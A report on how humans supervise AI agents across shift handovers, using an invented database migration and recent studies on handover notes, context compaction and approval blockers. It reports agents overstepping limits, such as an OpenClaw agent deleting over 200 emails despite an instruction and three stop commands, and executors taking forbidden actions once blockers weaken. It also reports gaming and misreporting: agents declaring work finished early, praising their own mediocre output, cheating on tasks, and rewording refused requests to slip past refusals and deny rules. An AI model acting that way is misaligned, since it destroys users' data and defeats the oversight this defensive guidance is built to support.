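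Most of this research compares 16-hour shifts with shifts of 24 hours or more, but a company is more likely to choose between 8 and 12 hours. The French guideline *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* cites the closest comparison, an intensive care trial that found no difference in harm to patients or continuity of care between 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules.

### How attention declines

Supervisors lose attention in two ways, and shift length mainly affects one of them. The first comes from watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. 8-hour and 12-hour shifts are both far longer than that, so the remedy is breaks and changes of task within the shift.

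The second is lack of sleep. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites an analysis of 60 studies in which people took a wide range of tests after less than 30 hours awake. Their performance dropped by 1.5 standard deviations, which would take an average performer down to about the bottom 7%. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* notes that in the earlier trial by Landrigan's group, electronic recordings also showed more lapses of attention among the residents on long shifts. A supervisor who works 12 hours and then goes home to sleep will be much less tired than these people. But one who starts a shift at eight in the evening after a day awake may have been up for 24 hours by the end.

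Agents may make the first problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues draw on automation research to argue that supervisors who seldom need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing, and are then least prepared when they have to. A more reliable agent would therefore be harder to supervise well. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and they did not measure how supervisors' performance changes over a shift.

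They do suggest ways for a company to find out. If a supervisor spends less and less time on each request but keeps approving the same share, their attention may be slipping. A company can also plant known errors in the agent's output, and give supervisors a break or replace them when they miss one. In the database migration, it might add a false "checked" mark to a report without changing the records. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge employees' performance. Supervisors who know how the company scores them may also learn to spot the planted errors and overlook the real ones.

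### A new person as a second look

Changing supervisors has drawbacks, but it allows rest, and the new person may also notice what the old one missed. Sun and colleagues cite a 1982 study, based on interviews with 91 American anesthesiologists, that linked relief staff to 9% of preventable errors. In 29% of those cases, the person taking over discovered the error or its cause. People tend to hold on to their first explanation of a problem, and someone who has just arrived has not formed one yet.

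The interviews show that this happens but not how often, because they depend on what people remembered and chose to tell. Relief can also introduce errors. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, lists wrong drugs or doses and a switch to an unsuitable anesthetic technique among the consequences of poor handovers. Interviews at another hospital in the same period found that staff changes had caused as many incidents as they had uncovered.

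Short breaks may work better than complete handovers. In a study of 140,754 operations at an American hospital, reviewed by Zou and colleagues, complete handovers made no significant difference to deaths and complications, but operations in which the anesthesia staff took breaks had about 7% lower odds of them. This could be because the staff were rested, because a colleague took a second look at the case, or because people take breaks when the patient is doing well. After a break, the person who knows the case best returns and can correct a misunderstanding. Half an hour of relief in the middle of a shift could therefore let a supervisor of agents rest while a colleague checks the run, without losing the knowledge built up since the start.

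### Eight-hour or twelve-hour shifts

Shortening shifts from 12 hours to 8 increases the number of handovers in the 72-hour migration from five to eight. If notes retain 97% of the items at each handover, the last supervisor knows about 78% of the original items (0.97⁸) instead of about 86% (0.97⁵).

To compare this loss with fatigue, suppose that a supervisor catches a mistake by the agent only if they know the relevant item and are paying attention. The first supervisor knows everything and later ones progressively less. Averaged over the whole run, supervisors know 89% of the items with 8-hour shifts and 93% with 12-hour shifts. Suppose also that people are equally alert for the first eight hours, and that in the last four hours of a 12-hour shift they catch a share *d* fewer of the mistakes they could have caught. Those four hours are a third of the shift, so the two schedules are equally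 good when

0.93 × (1 − *d*/3) = 0.89

With unrounded figures, *d* is about 13%. If supervisors lose more than that in hours nine to twelve, the shorter shifts are better despite the three extra handovers.

How often supervisors should change depends heavily on how well the handovers work. The table shows the same calculation for supervisors who use notes and recover 30% of the missing items from the log each time, and for supervisors who use the printed sheet, which retained 99.8% of the facts at each handover.

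| Method | Known to last supervisor, 8-hour shifts | Known to last supervisor, 12-hour shifts | Drop in hours 9–12 that favors 8-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 78% | 86% | more than 13% |
| Notes, with 30% of missing items recovered | 94% | 94% | more than 3% |
| Printed sheet | 98% | 99% | more than 1% |

When the written record is good, an additional handover does little harm, so even slight fatigue justifies shorter shifts. A company with poor records would do better to improve them before shortening its shifts.

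None of the hospital trials measured how much worse people perform in hours nine to twelve of a shift, so a company would have to measure this with planted errors. If supervisors catch 80% of them in the first eight hours and 70% in the last four, the company would need roughly 290 planted errors in each period for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Several companies could pool their results to reach that number.

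The calculation leaves out some drawbacks and benefits of changing supervisors. People may make more errors just after taking over, which is a reason to change less often. But newcomers may also notice mistakes that earlier supervisors missed. If each newcomer had, for illustration, a 10% chance of noticing a mistake that had gone unnoticed since the first shift, eight newcomers would catch it 57% of the time and five would catch it 41% of the time. The chances will be lower if each newcomer trusts the previous supervisor's account without checking it. Supervisors can also return to the same work. With 12-hour shifts, two people can alternate for the whole migration, and each comes back remembering things the other was never told. This could make the real loss smaller than the calculated one, although what a returning supervisor remembers may be out of date.

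### When to make the change

Once a company has chosen a shift length, it still has to decide when in the work one supervisor should replace another. Bilimoria, who led the FIRST trial, told Northwestern University (2016) that patients want the doctor who knows them during the critical parts of their care, and that a handover can follow once they are stable. Sun and colleagues found some support for this in heart surgery. Compared with no handover, the 30-day death rate was 2.25 times as high when the handover came during or after the patient's time on the heart-lung machine, and 1.73 times as high when it came before. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the researchers had to estimate when the time on the machine began. The startup at Texas City, which was handed over half-finished, is a clearer warning.

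In the migration, a natural stopping point is after the agent has copied a table and compared it with the original. A bad time to change supervisors is while the agent is connecting the invoicing software to the new system, because some invoices may already come from the new database while others still come from the old. The supervisor should not let the agent begin such a step unless it can finish before the shift ends. If the step overruns, the outgoing supervisor should stay until it is complete. In FIRST, patients did no worse when residents could stay longer, which gives some reassurance about this flexibility. They did no better either, so the extension needs a limit, perhaps an hour, after which the outgoing supervisor's fatigue becomes the greater concern.

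A supervisor can often create a quiet stage for the handover by telling the agent to finish its current batch and then pause, whereas an anesthesiologist has to wait for the operation to reach one. The shift plan can therefore give a window for the handover, such as 7:30 to 8:30, instead of a fixed time.

If several people supervise a group of runs, they should not all change at once. At Texas City, nobody on the day shift had seen the night's work, so nobody could correct the day operator's understanding of the unit. HandiCAP's supervising anesthesiologists may have prevented this kind of gap, but the trial did not test staggered changes, so the case for staggering rests mainly on reasoning. A company running four migrations could change each run's supervisor at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and change the lead who follows all four at 2 p.m. and 2 a.m. Whenever a run's supervisor changed, the lead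 would have followed the run for six hours, long enough to remember that the legal department had called but probably not which 40 customers it had named.

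## Choosing the form and contents of the agent's state summary

A supervisor who takes over the migration at 8 a.m. on the second day has to find out how far the agent has got. They could inspect the half-filled database or read the full log. The agent could also write them a summary, either in free prose or as a structured note with fixed fields such as "failed attempts" and "next action". Nobody seems to have compared these four options for human supervisors, but researchers have compared them for AI agents that take over from other agents.

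### An experiment with interrupted coding agents

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, stopped coding agents partway through a task and had a second agent, the successor, finish it. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a repair works. Each task would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. A model called Qwen started every task. They interrupted Qwen after its first change to the code, after the first test or other check that followed, and, if a check failed, after its next change. This gave 181 interruption points.

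At each point they froze the files and gave them to successors along with the original task description. One successor received nothing else, while the others also received the full log, a prose summary or a structured note. There were 2,172 takeovers across three successor models (Qwen itself, Gemma and Devstral).

Each cell in the table gives the results for Qwen, Gemma and Devstral, in that order. An event is either an action by the model or a result from a tool.

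| Successor received | Median events to finish | Share of takeovers solved | Text added to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 / 49 / 175 | 46% / 43% / 34% | none |
| Files and full log | 41 / 21 / 73 | 53% / 49% / 49% | about 80,000 characters |
| Files and prose summary | 53 / 33 / 123 | 51% / 44% / 44% | about 2,600 characters |
| Files and structured note | 55 / 39 / 125 | 51% / 44% / 45% | about 2,800 characters |

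Giving the successor any account of the earlier work, rather than files alone, reduced the median number of events by 20 to 59% and the total number of prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. Even the log reduced the total, although it made the first prompt about 12 times as long. Every step resends the whole prompt, so a successor that needs fewer steps can use fewer tokens overall even if its prompt is longer.

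The effect on solved tasks was smaller. The full log raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points. The summary and the note raised it by about 10 points for Devstral, but by 5 points or less for Qwen and Gemma, which could be due to chance.

Some of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the interruption points, Qwen's code already passed the official tests. Devstral ended with failing code in 14 of these cases when it had only the files, and in one when it also had the prose summary. A supervisor could make the same mistake by telling the agent to copy a table again, which would overwrite repairs the agent had already made and checked.

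The structured note did no better overall than the prose summary. KC and Budathoki still prefer it because every note covers the same points, which makes it easier to inspect. The fixed fields helped in some cases and hurt in others. In one task, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the fault, the relevant test and what was still uncertain about the partial repair. In another, the note left it unclear whether the code had passed its checks, and the successor that read it failed, while those with the log and the prose summary succeeded.

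### Why a failed test made takeovers harder

Successors given only the files needed the most events when they took over just after Qwen had changed its code in response to a failed check. Qwen itself, as the successor, needed a median of 122 events at that point, compared with 101 after the first change and 93 after the first check. The other two models showed the same pattern.

The files show the latest code, but not which test failed, what the error was, or that the last change was an attempt to fix it. The successor has to rerun the tests to find out. These tasks may also have been harder to begin with, since only 31 of the 75 runs reached this point. With the full log, Devstral solved 12 of the 31 instead of 6, and Qwen solved 15 instead of 11. But Gemma solved 10 with the prose summary and 12 without it, so an account of a failure does not always help.

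The same information can go missing in the migration. Suppose the agent first copied the orders table in batches of 50,000 rows, the old database stopped responding, and the agent switched to batches of 5,000. The new database contains the same rows either way. An incoming supervisor who thinks the copying is slow might tell the agent to use larger batches, and the old database could stop responding again.

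### How long a person would take to read each form

At six characters per word, including the space, and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 53 minutes to read the 80,000 characters of log and about two minutes to read the structured note. One log in ten would take more than an hour and a half, and the longest would take about five hours. These estimates are low because code and error messages are slower to read than ordinary prose.

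The log was the most useful form for the models, which can read 80,000 characters within seconds. An incoming supervisor would need an hour of the shift to read it, while the agent kept working. The two short forms suit a person much better, because they achieved between a third and four-fifths of the log's reduction in events and are about a thirtieth as long.

These tasks were short, and the advantage should grow on longer runs because a log gets longer with every action. A company can limit a note's length, although a three-day migration probably has more to report than a small software repair.

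The percentages should not be applied to supervisors. The successors were mid-sized models (24 to 31 billion parameters) that had to do the remaining work themselves, whereas a supervisor judges and directs someone else's work. But the experiment does show that a work product can lack important information even when every file is intact, and this should hold for human readers too.

### When an account of the earlier work misleads

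More information is not always better. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models, switching between a weaker and a stronger one during a task. The experiment used two pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, and the outgoing model wrote the summary. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the Claude pair first.

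| Successor received | Stronger model took over from weaker | Weaker model took over from stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Files and full log | 69.2 / 67.5 | 65.6 / 81.0 |
| Files and summary | 71.8 / 68.8 | 66.8 / 79.8 |
| Files only | 72.4 / 79.7 | 60.9 / 75.4 |

The weaker models did better with an account of the stronger model's work, but the stronger models did best with no account, especially in the GPT pair. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's wrong turns may anchor a stronger one, as a first guess can anchor a person. The models in KC and Budathoki's experiment were all of similar size, which may be why the log helped every successor.

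A human supervisor may know the company's customers far better than the agent does but know much less about the current state of the tables. The supervisor therefore needs the agent's facts, but its explanations could keep them from noticing a mistake. It seems sensible to put the facts first and label the agent's explanation as a hypothesis, though nobody has tested this order on supervisors.

The stronger models' success with files alone doesn't justify giving supervisors only the new database. Every successor in these coding tasks had the complete task description, so it already knew what to do. In the migration, the legal department's request to leave 40 customers' records alone arrives separately, and the new database contains no trace of it.

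### Exact details lost in instructions

A summary can also be accurate in general but omit the one word its reader needs. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened when one agent gave work to another. In the test, a lead agent asks a simulated customer what they need, then writes instructions for a second agent, which sees only those instructions and writes the program.

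In some tasks the finished program had to read attached documents from a data field called `file_data`. The researchers searched the instructions and the code for that exact name. In 29 of 292 builds (10%), the lead agent knew the name but never passed it on, and the program did not use it. Only 126 builds involved attachments, so this happened in 23% of the builds where it could.

In one case the lead agent described the document text as "whatever is in the input", without naming the field. The second agent guessed three wrong field names, so the program never received the contracts it was supposed to review. Builds for that task that had lost the field name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

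The newest models did better. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in their 18 builds with attachments, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it most often, in 8 of 18. But the researchers could count these losses only because an exact name is easy to search for. They could not measure how often the lead agent left out a customer's answer or a business rule.

Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the second agent the specification as a file, so that it doesn't have to rely on the lead agent's paraphrase. Similarly, if a state summary mentions "40 customers in litigation", the software should attach the list of customer numbers. Unlike the second agent, which had only the text, a supervisor can ask the agent which customers it means, but they will ask only if they notice that something is missing.

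### Progress files and journals in current use

Companies already have their agents keep notes, mostly for other agents to read. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares an agent that starts with an empty context window to an engineer who arrives for a shift with no memory of the last one. Anthropic had seen agents fail in two ways. Some attempted too much at once and ran out of context, leaving half-built features without explanation. Others, later in a project, saw how much was already there and declared the job finished.

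To address this, Anthropic has the first agent create a progress file and a list of everything the finished product must do. For a copy of Anthropic's own chat website, the list had more than 200 entries, all initially marked as failing. Each later agent works on one part, then updates the record. In the list, later agents may change only whether an entry is marked as passing. Anthropic's guidance for developers recommends a similar division, with test results in a structured file and general progress in free text.

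Developers may drop such notes as models improve. In a follow-up from March 2026, Anthropic explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish prematurely when it believed its context window was nearly full. Anthropic therefore replaced the agent at intervals with a fresh one that received a structured handover. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction. A company that does the same still needs a note for its supervisors, even if the agent doesn't need one.

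*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a run of several days in which Claude wrote software for calculations about the early universe. Mishra-Sharma had Claude keep a progress file and recommends recording failed approaches in it, with the reason each one failed, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. His example names a method for solving equations, explains why it did not suit the problem, and gives its replacement.

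Slack uses a journal for its security investigations. The agent in charge records each entry as a decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis, and can add a priority and references to the evidence. The software adds the time and the stage of the investigation. Another agent reviews the findings and builds a timeline that lists only the three most important gaps. Agents receive these documents and no earlier messages, partly because Slack believes too much history could make them less responsive to new information.

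In these examples the reader is usually another agent. A developer who writes at slhck.info uses such notes himself when he returns to a project after two or three days. He prefers them to automatic compaction because he can see which assumptions were kept. His agents record the original goal, the work done, the important files, the current state and the next steps. He most values the list of "undocumented gotchas", the constraints and dead ends an agent discovered but never wrote into the project. His account is one person's experience, but it is closer to a supervisor's situation than the experiments are.

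### Eight fields and the evidence for them

These experiments and practices suggest giving a human supervisor a note with eight fields. The evidence supports some fields better than others, and none of the experiments removed one field at a time to measure its effect.

The *goal* should include what counts as finished, because an agent may otherwise stop too early, as Anthropic's did. It should also copy the original instruction word for word, because an agent restating it can lose details, as happened with the field name.

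Completed work needs two fields, *done and verified* and *done and unverified*. The first keeps a successor from repeating or damaging finished work, as Devstral did. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which an agent had matched a list of items to their prices. When the software shortened the agent's context and hid its records, the agent treated the prices as unreliable and extracted them from the document again. The second field makes a supervisor less likely to assume that a line such as "billing table copied" means the copy was verified.

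An entry should count as verified only if it names the check and the result. Anthropic found that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it even when it is mediocre. Naming the check also shows how much it covered. For a while, Mishra-Sharma's agent tested its software with only one set of input values, so a report that "all tests passed" would have been true but misleading.

*Tried and failed* has the most direct support, from the takeovers after a failed check and from Mishra-Sharma's experience. It should also include faults that have gone away, like the sticking gauge at Buncefield.

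The *current hypothesis* is the agent's proposed explanation for whatever is still unexplained. Slack records it separately from confirmed findings. KC and Budathoki's work supports this separation, because some successors in it trusted a predecessor's interpretation without checking it and continued in an unproductive direction.

The case for *next planned actions* rests more on common practice than on measurement. Each action should include its reason if that isn't obvious. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an agent that maintains research records. The agent can see what the records contain but not why an earlier session organized them that way, so its designers added a log with a few lines of reasons for each session. In the migration, one such line would explain why the agent is leaving the billing table until last.

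*Open worries* helped in the coding task that only the reader of the structured note solved, but that is a single case. Slack's limit of three gaps is a useful model because a supervisor may skim a list of 30.

The coding experiments provide no evidence about *blockers*. KC and Budathoki's note had no field for them, and their tasks did not need one. The state summary includes this field because of accidents such as Piper Alpha. How to word a blocker so that it stays in force is a separate problem.

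### What the software can fill in

KC and Budathoki's software filled half of their 14 fields directly from the files and the log. These fields included which files had changed, the last test command and its result. A model wrote the other half, which included its understanding of the problem, the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action.

In the migration, software can copy the goal from the original instruction, list finished steps by whether a comparison followed, and add failed commands and pending requests for approval. The agent has to explain why an attempt failed and give its current beliefs, its plans and any problems it expects. The note should show whether the software or the agent supplied each entry, because the agent's entries are most likely to contain errors of judgment, and the incoming supervisor has to check for those against the log. The software can report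 that a comparison ran and found no differences, but not whether the comparison was thorough enough.

Software can also carry entries from one shift to the next unchanged, which avoids gradually losing information as the agent rewrites the summary each time. The agent would add new entries and mark old ones as closed, just as Anthropic's agents change a feature's status without rewriting its description.

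Fixed fields work only for information that someone anticipated. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends a structured record for experiments whose state the designers can define in advance, and warns that the record cannot restore anything it leaves out. A note therefore needs space for free text, where the outgoing supervisor can add what the log lacks, such as a phone call.

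### The migration's note at hour 24

The following note is for the supervisor who starts at 8 a.m. on the second day. The details are invented, and the numbers in parentheses refer to places in the log.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move all 14 tables to the new system by hour 72, with every record matching the original. Then connect the company's other software. Full instruction attached. | Software |
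| Done and verified | 8 tables copied. Comparison of every row found no differences, 6:52 a.m. (6310). List attached. | Software |
| Done and unverified | Orders: all rows copied, 7:31 a.m.; no comparison yet (6488). Customers: copied and compared; 212 addresses differ (5920). | Software |
| Tried and failed | Orders in batches of 50,000 rows: old database stopped responding, 1:50 a.m. (4946). | Software |
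| | Batches were probably too large. 5,000 rows has worked since 2:05 a.m. | Agent |
| Current hypothesis | The 212 differences are only formatting, such as "St." for "Street". I read 20 of them. | Agent |
| Next planned actions | 1. Compare orders, about two hours. 2. Correct the 212 addresses, except for customers on the legal department's list. 3. Copy three small tables. 4. Copy billing last, after tonight's invoices go out. | Agent |
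| Open worries | Some old dates have no time zone. The comparison ignores this, so it could miss errors. | Agent |
| | Some of the 212 addresses look like real errors to me. Not checked. | Outgoing supervisor |
| | I restarted the old database by hand at 1:55 a.m. The log shows only slow requests. | Outgoing supervisor |
| Blockers | Do not delete old records until the data protection officer approves. Answer expected on day 3. | Software |
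| | Do not alter the records of the 40 customers on the attached list until the legal department agrees. | Agent, from the legal department's ticket |

The note takes a little over a minute to read. Its most useful line may be the one about the restart. The agent attributes the old database's recovery to smaller batches, which is reasonable given the information it had. But the supervisor restarted the database ten minutes before the smaller batches began, so the restart could have fixed the problem instead. If the database stops again during the day, the incoming supervisor will know that this has happened before and that the agent's explanation may be wrong.

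## Keeping prohibitions and pending approvals in force

The note at hour 24 lists the deletion of the old records as a blocker. By hour 60 the agent may have rewritten its summary several times, and the line could read, "Final step: delete old records. Data protection sign-off expected today." Anyone checking for the approval would still find it mentioned, but deletion is now a step in the plan and the approval seems sure to arrive. A supervisor who wants to finish on time might let the agent go ahead without it.

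### How a requirement turns into a remark

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this failure with AI agents. In each of its invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company, one action was forbidden until someone approved it. A reviewer model read the full record, a second model wrote a note, and a third, the executor, read the note and chose an action from a fixed list. The executor knew the goal but could not see the company's policy. The reviewer identified the missing approval in all 1,296 trials, which covered six model configurations, so any later failure arose in the note or in how the executor used it.

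In the control trials, the note included the full blocker. None of these blockers weakened, and the executor never took the forbidden action. In the other trials, the second model rewrote the blocker in one of five ways. The table illustrates each with an invented rewording of the deletion rule. Where the researchers tried several versions, it gives the rates for the most damaging one.

| Rewriting | What the deletion rule might become | Blockers weakened | Forbidden action taken |
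|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the approval downstream | "Next shift to check whether approval is needed." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression | "Approval pending." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitting the blocker into a plan | "Delete by hour 72 and keep data protection informed." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeating that the risk is low | "All agree that deletion is routine at this point." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Citing a precedent | "The officer approved this step in the last migration." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

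A blocker counted as weakened if the note no longer made the action depend on the approval. The scoring relied partly on labels from the model that wrote the note, so five other models checked 240 notes without being told how each was produced. A majority of the five found a weakened blocker in 90% of the rewritten or partly repaired notes and in under 2% of the largely intact ones.

Compression damaged almost every note, but leaving the approval to the next reader led to the forbidden action about twice as often as compression did. A compressed note may only be vague, while a note that leaves the approval to the next reader also implies that this reader may decide. Supervisors should be especially careful to avoid this change, because "the next shift can sort out the approval" is natural to write at the end of a long day.

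### Which words restored the blocker

The researchers then tried to repair 64 damaged notes. Without repairs, the executor took the forbidden action in 85.2% of trials. They added four fields: a stop label, the unmet condition, the person responsible for resolving it, and what the executor was permitted to do instead. Forbidden actions fell to zero, and the executor recognized the blocker in 99.2% of trials, up from 6.2%. Omitting only the stop label raised forbidden actions to 7.0% of trials, while omitting any other single field kept them at zero.

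A second test, with newly written notes, added the fields one at a time.

| Added to the note | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Unmet condition only | 73.4% |
| Responsible person only | 21.9% |
| Permitted fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop label only | 0% |
| All four fields | 0% |

Telling the executor that an approval was missing made little difference unless the note also included an instruction to stop. The stop label worked partly because the researchers had told the executor to treat the note as authoritative, obey explicit blockers and treat mere caveats as non-binding. The fallback result is also hard to interpret, because the researchers replaced the note's recommended action when they added a fallback.

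They also left the damaged notes unchanged and told the executor to check for authorization before acting. This cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes still contained a weakened blocker. A company that looked only at the executor's actions would conclude that the handover had worked, and would pass the same damaged note to the next reader, who might not check.

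### Whether people would do better

Nobody has repeated the experiment with human supervisors, and its results varied too much between models to estimate a rate for people. Across all conditions, including the controls, one configuration of DeepSeek's V4 Pro took the forbidden action in 58.3% of trials, while GPT-5.4-mini never did.

People have some advantages. No one tells a supervisor to ignore caveats, and a supervisor who reads "approval pending" can phone the data protection officer. But people get tired, have deadlines, and hesitate to hold up a colleague's plan, and people in many offices would recognize the wordings in the table.

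A supervisor is probably more likely to miss a restriction left out of the handover note if they don't know it from elsewhere. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, had software shorten the conversation, and then asked the models to do what the rule forbade. After the shortening, violations of rules specific to one organization, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because the models often refused such requests without any rule. Similarly, an experienced supervisor may hesitate before deleting personal data whatever the note says, but wouldn't know to leave 40 particular customers alone unless told.

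### A wrong and a right wording

The four fields give a simple template for the deletion rule.

| | Wording |
|---|---|
| Wrong | Data protection sign-off outstanding, expected day 3. Then delete old records and close the project. |
| Right | **STOP: do not delete any records from the old database.** Unmet condition: the data protection officer has not approved the deletion. Only the data protection officer can lift this. Until then: keep the old database running and continue copying and comparing. |

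Both versions mention the approval and the officer's department. The wrong one presents the deletion as the next thing to do, and a supervisor on day 3 could take the date as the end of the restriction. The right one has no date, so the rule stays in force if the officer is late. An expected answer belongs in a separate list of pending requests. The blocker in the hour-24 note forbids the deletion and names the officer, but it includes the date and gives no fallback.

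The fallback matters more to a supervisor than the experiment suggests. If the old server is running out of space, someone who knows only that deletion is forbidden has to choose between breaking the rule and letting the migration fail. A permitted alternative, such as adding disk space, lets them avoid both.

### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction can remove a blocker altogether. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete from her inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Screenshots in her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, show her telling it to stop three times within about two minutes. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to TechBriefly (2026), it deleted more than 200 emails.

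Yue said the agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. This is plausible, but the evidence is her own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her. She had also tried to remove all instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as unsure whether she had missed one. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new ones.

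Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the explanation by running a similar inbox task 100 times with a different model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction (8%) and 28 of the 75 where it had not (37%). Compaction can therefore cause this kind of failure, whether or not it caused Yue's.

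Estimates of how often instructions survive summarization differ widely. When Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations, the summarizers kept only 17% of them on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction. The 81% figure is probably closer to ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues placed their instructions in unrelated conversations and tested mostly smaller models.

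But Salle and colleagues found that the summaries omitted 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch, much worse than that average, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build. An agent can reread its files to see what it is building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the prohibition.

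The losses also accumulate over repeated summaries. In another of their tests, agents had three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the software included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7, though both models have successors that may do better. A missing rule doesn't prove that compaction caused a violation, since the agents that cheated in these runs had started cheating before the first compaction.

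During a handover, the agent and the incoming supervisor can both lose track of a blocker. If the deletion rule is no longer in the agent's context, the agent may ask to delete the old records, and the supervisor won't find the rule in the agent's state summary.

### Keeping blockers outside the summary

The remedy is to store blockers in a separate list that no model rewrites, and to have software copy that list word for word into the agent's context after every compaction and into every state summary. Chen tested copying into the context after compaction. With the rule in full view, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials, and when software restored the original wording, the rate returned to zero. In a further test, agents with the restored rule still completed 99% of permitted requests.

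*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) supports the same method for facts. It describes a coding agent that had to remember ten facts through repeated compactions. Without outside help, the agent's context contained none of them after 106 of 108 compactions. When software reinserted the facts after each compaction, all ten were present after all 138 compactions.

Someone still has to put each blocker on the list. Wang and colleagues had a small model read the user's messages and copy out any instructions that should stay in force, which preserved more than 90% of them. In the migration, this would catch the deletion rule if a supervisor had typed it, but would miss the legal department's request, which the agent found in a ticket. The supervisor should therefore manually add restrictions that arrive through tickets, phone calls or email.

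Even an exact copy of the instruction may not be enough if the rest of the summary contradicts it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one example, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. The list of planned actions should therefore mark the deletion of the old records as blocked, so that it doesn't contradict the prohibition.

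For a blocker this serious, the software should also be able to prevent the action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes three levels of protection in its coding agent, Claude Code. A user can state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", and a second model then blocks matching actions. That model rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if compaction removes it. An "ask" rule in the settings always sends the request to a person. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and neither model can override it.

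Even when a deny rule blocks some commands, an agent may reach the same result with a command the rule does not cover. In the migration, the company can give the agent a database account that has no right to delete old records, and an administrator would grant that right only after the officer approves. Protecting the 40 customers takes more work because the agent must be able to edit other records in the same table, but the database can reject changes to the records of customers on the list.

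A list that keeps everything will also keep blockers that no longer apply, so it needs a rule for removing them. Anthropic specifies that a limit stated in conversation stays in force until the user lifts it, even if Claude believes the condition has been met. The list should follow the same rule. When the officer approves the deletion, the supervisor closes the entry and attaches the approval, including exactly what it covers. In one of Sun, Wang and colleagues' examples, an approval for one ticket came to cover a copy of that ticket because the note didn't say that the approval was not transferable. Likewise, permission to delete the old orders table should not extend to the customers table.

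### Recording refusals

A refusal leaves no trace in the work itself, because the agent doesn't carry out the refused action. Suppose the old server runs short of disk space at 4 p.m. on the second day, and the agent asks to delete the eight tables it has already copied and verified. The supervisor refuses because the data protection officer has not approved the deletion. By 9 p.m. another supervisor is on duty, and compaction has removed the refusal from the agent's context. The agent now asks to "clear redundant tables to free space". The request sounds sensible, and the new supervisor may grant it without knowing that a colleague has already refused it.

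Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those are probably for safe, routine commands, and Anthropic uses the figure to argue for asking people less often. But a supervisor who approves nearly everything is unlikely to pause at a familiar-sounding request unless something marks it as different.

Existing software records some refusals, but not in a form designed for a successor. When Claude Code's second model blocks an action, the program usually adds it to a list of recent denials. Anthropic says the list shows Claude's description of a shell command, not the command itself, and that the reason given is usually just that the model blocked it. A user can select an entry and let the agent try again. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the program goes back to asking the user for permission,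 so a supervisor who has just arrived could receive a request that the software has already turned down.

A useful record needs the exact action, who refused it, when and why, and what would change the answer. The software should compare new requests with earlier refusals by what they would affect, since the agent may word the same request differently, and show any match beside the approval button. No experiment has tested whether this changes what supervisors approve, but it costs little and gives them information they would otherwise lack. For the request at 4 p.m., the entry could be:

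| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested action | Delete eight verified tables from the old database to free disk space. Exact command attached. |
| Decision | Refused by the day supervisor, 4:10 p.m., day 2. |
| Reason | The data protection officer has not approved any deletion. |
| What would change the answer | The officer's approval, naming these tables. |
| Permitted instead | Pause copying and ask the server team for more disk space. |

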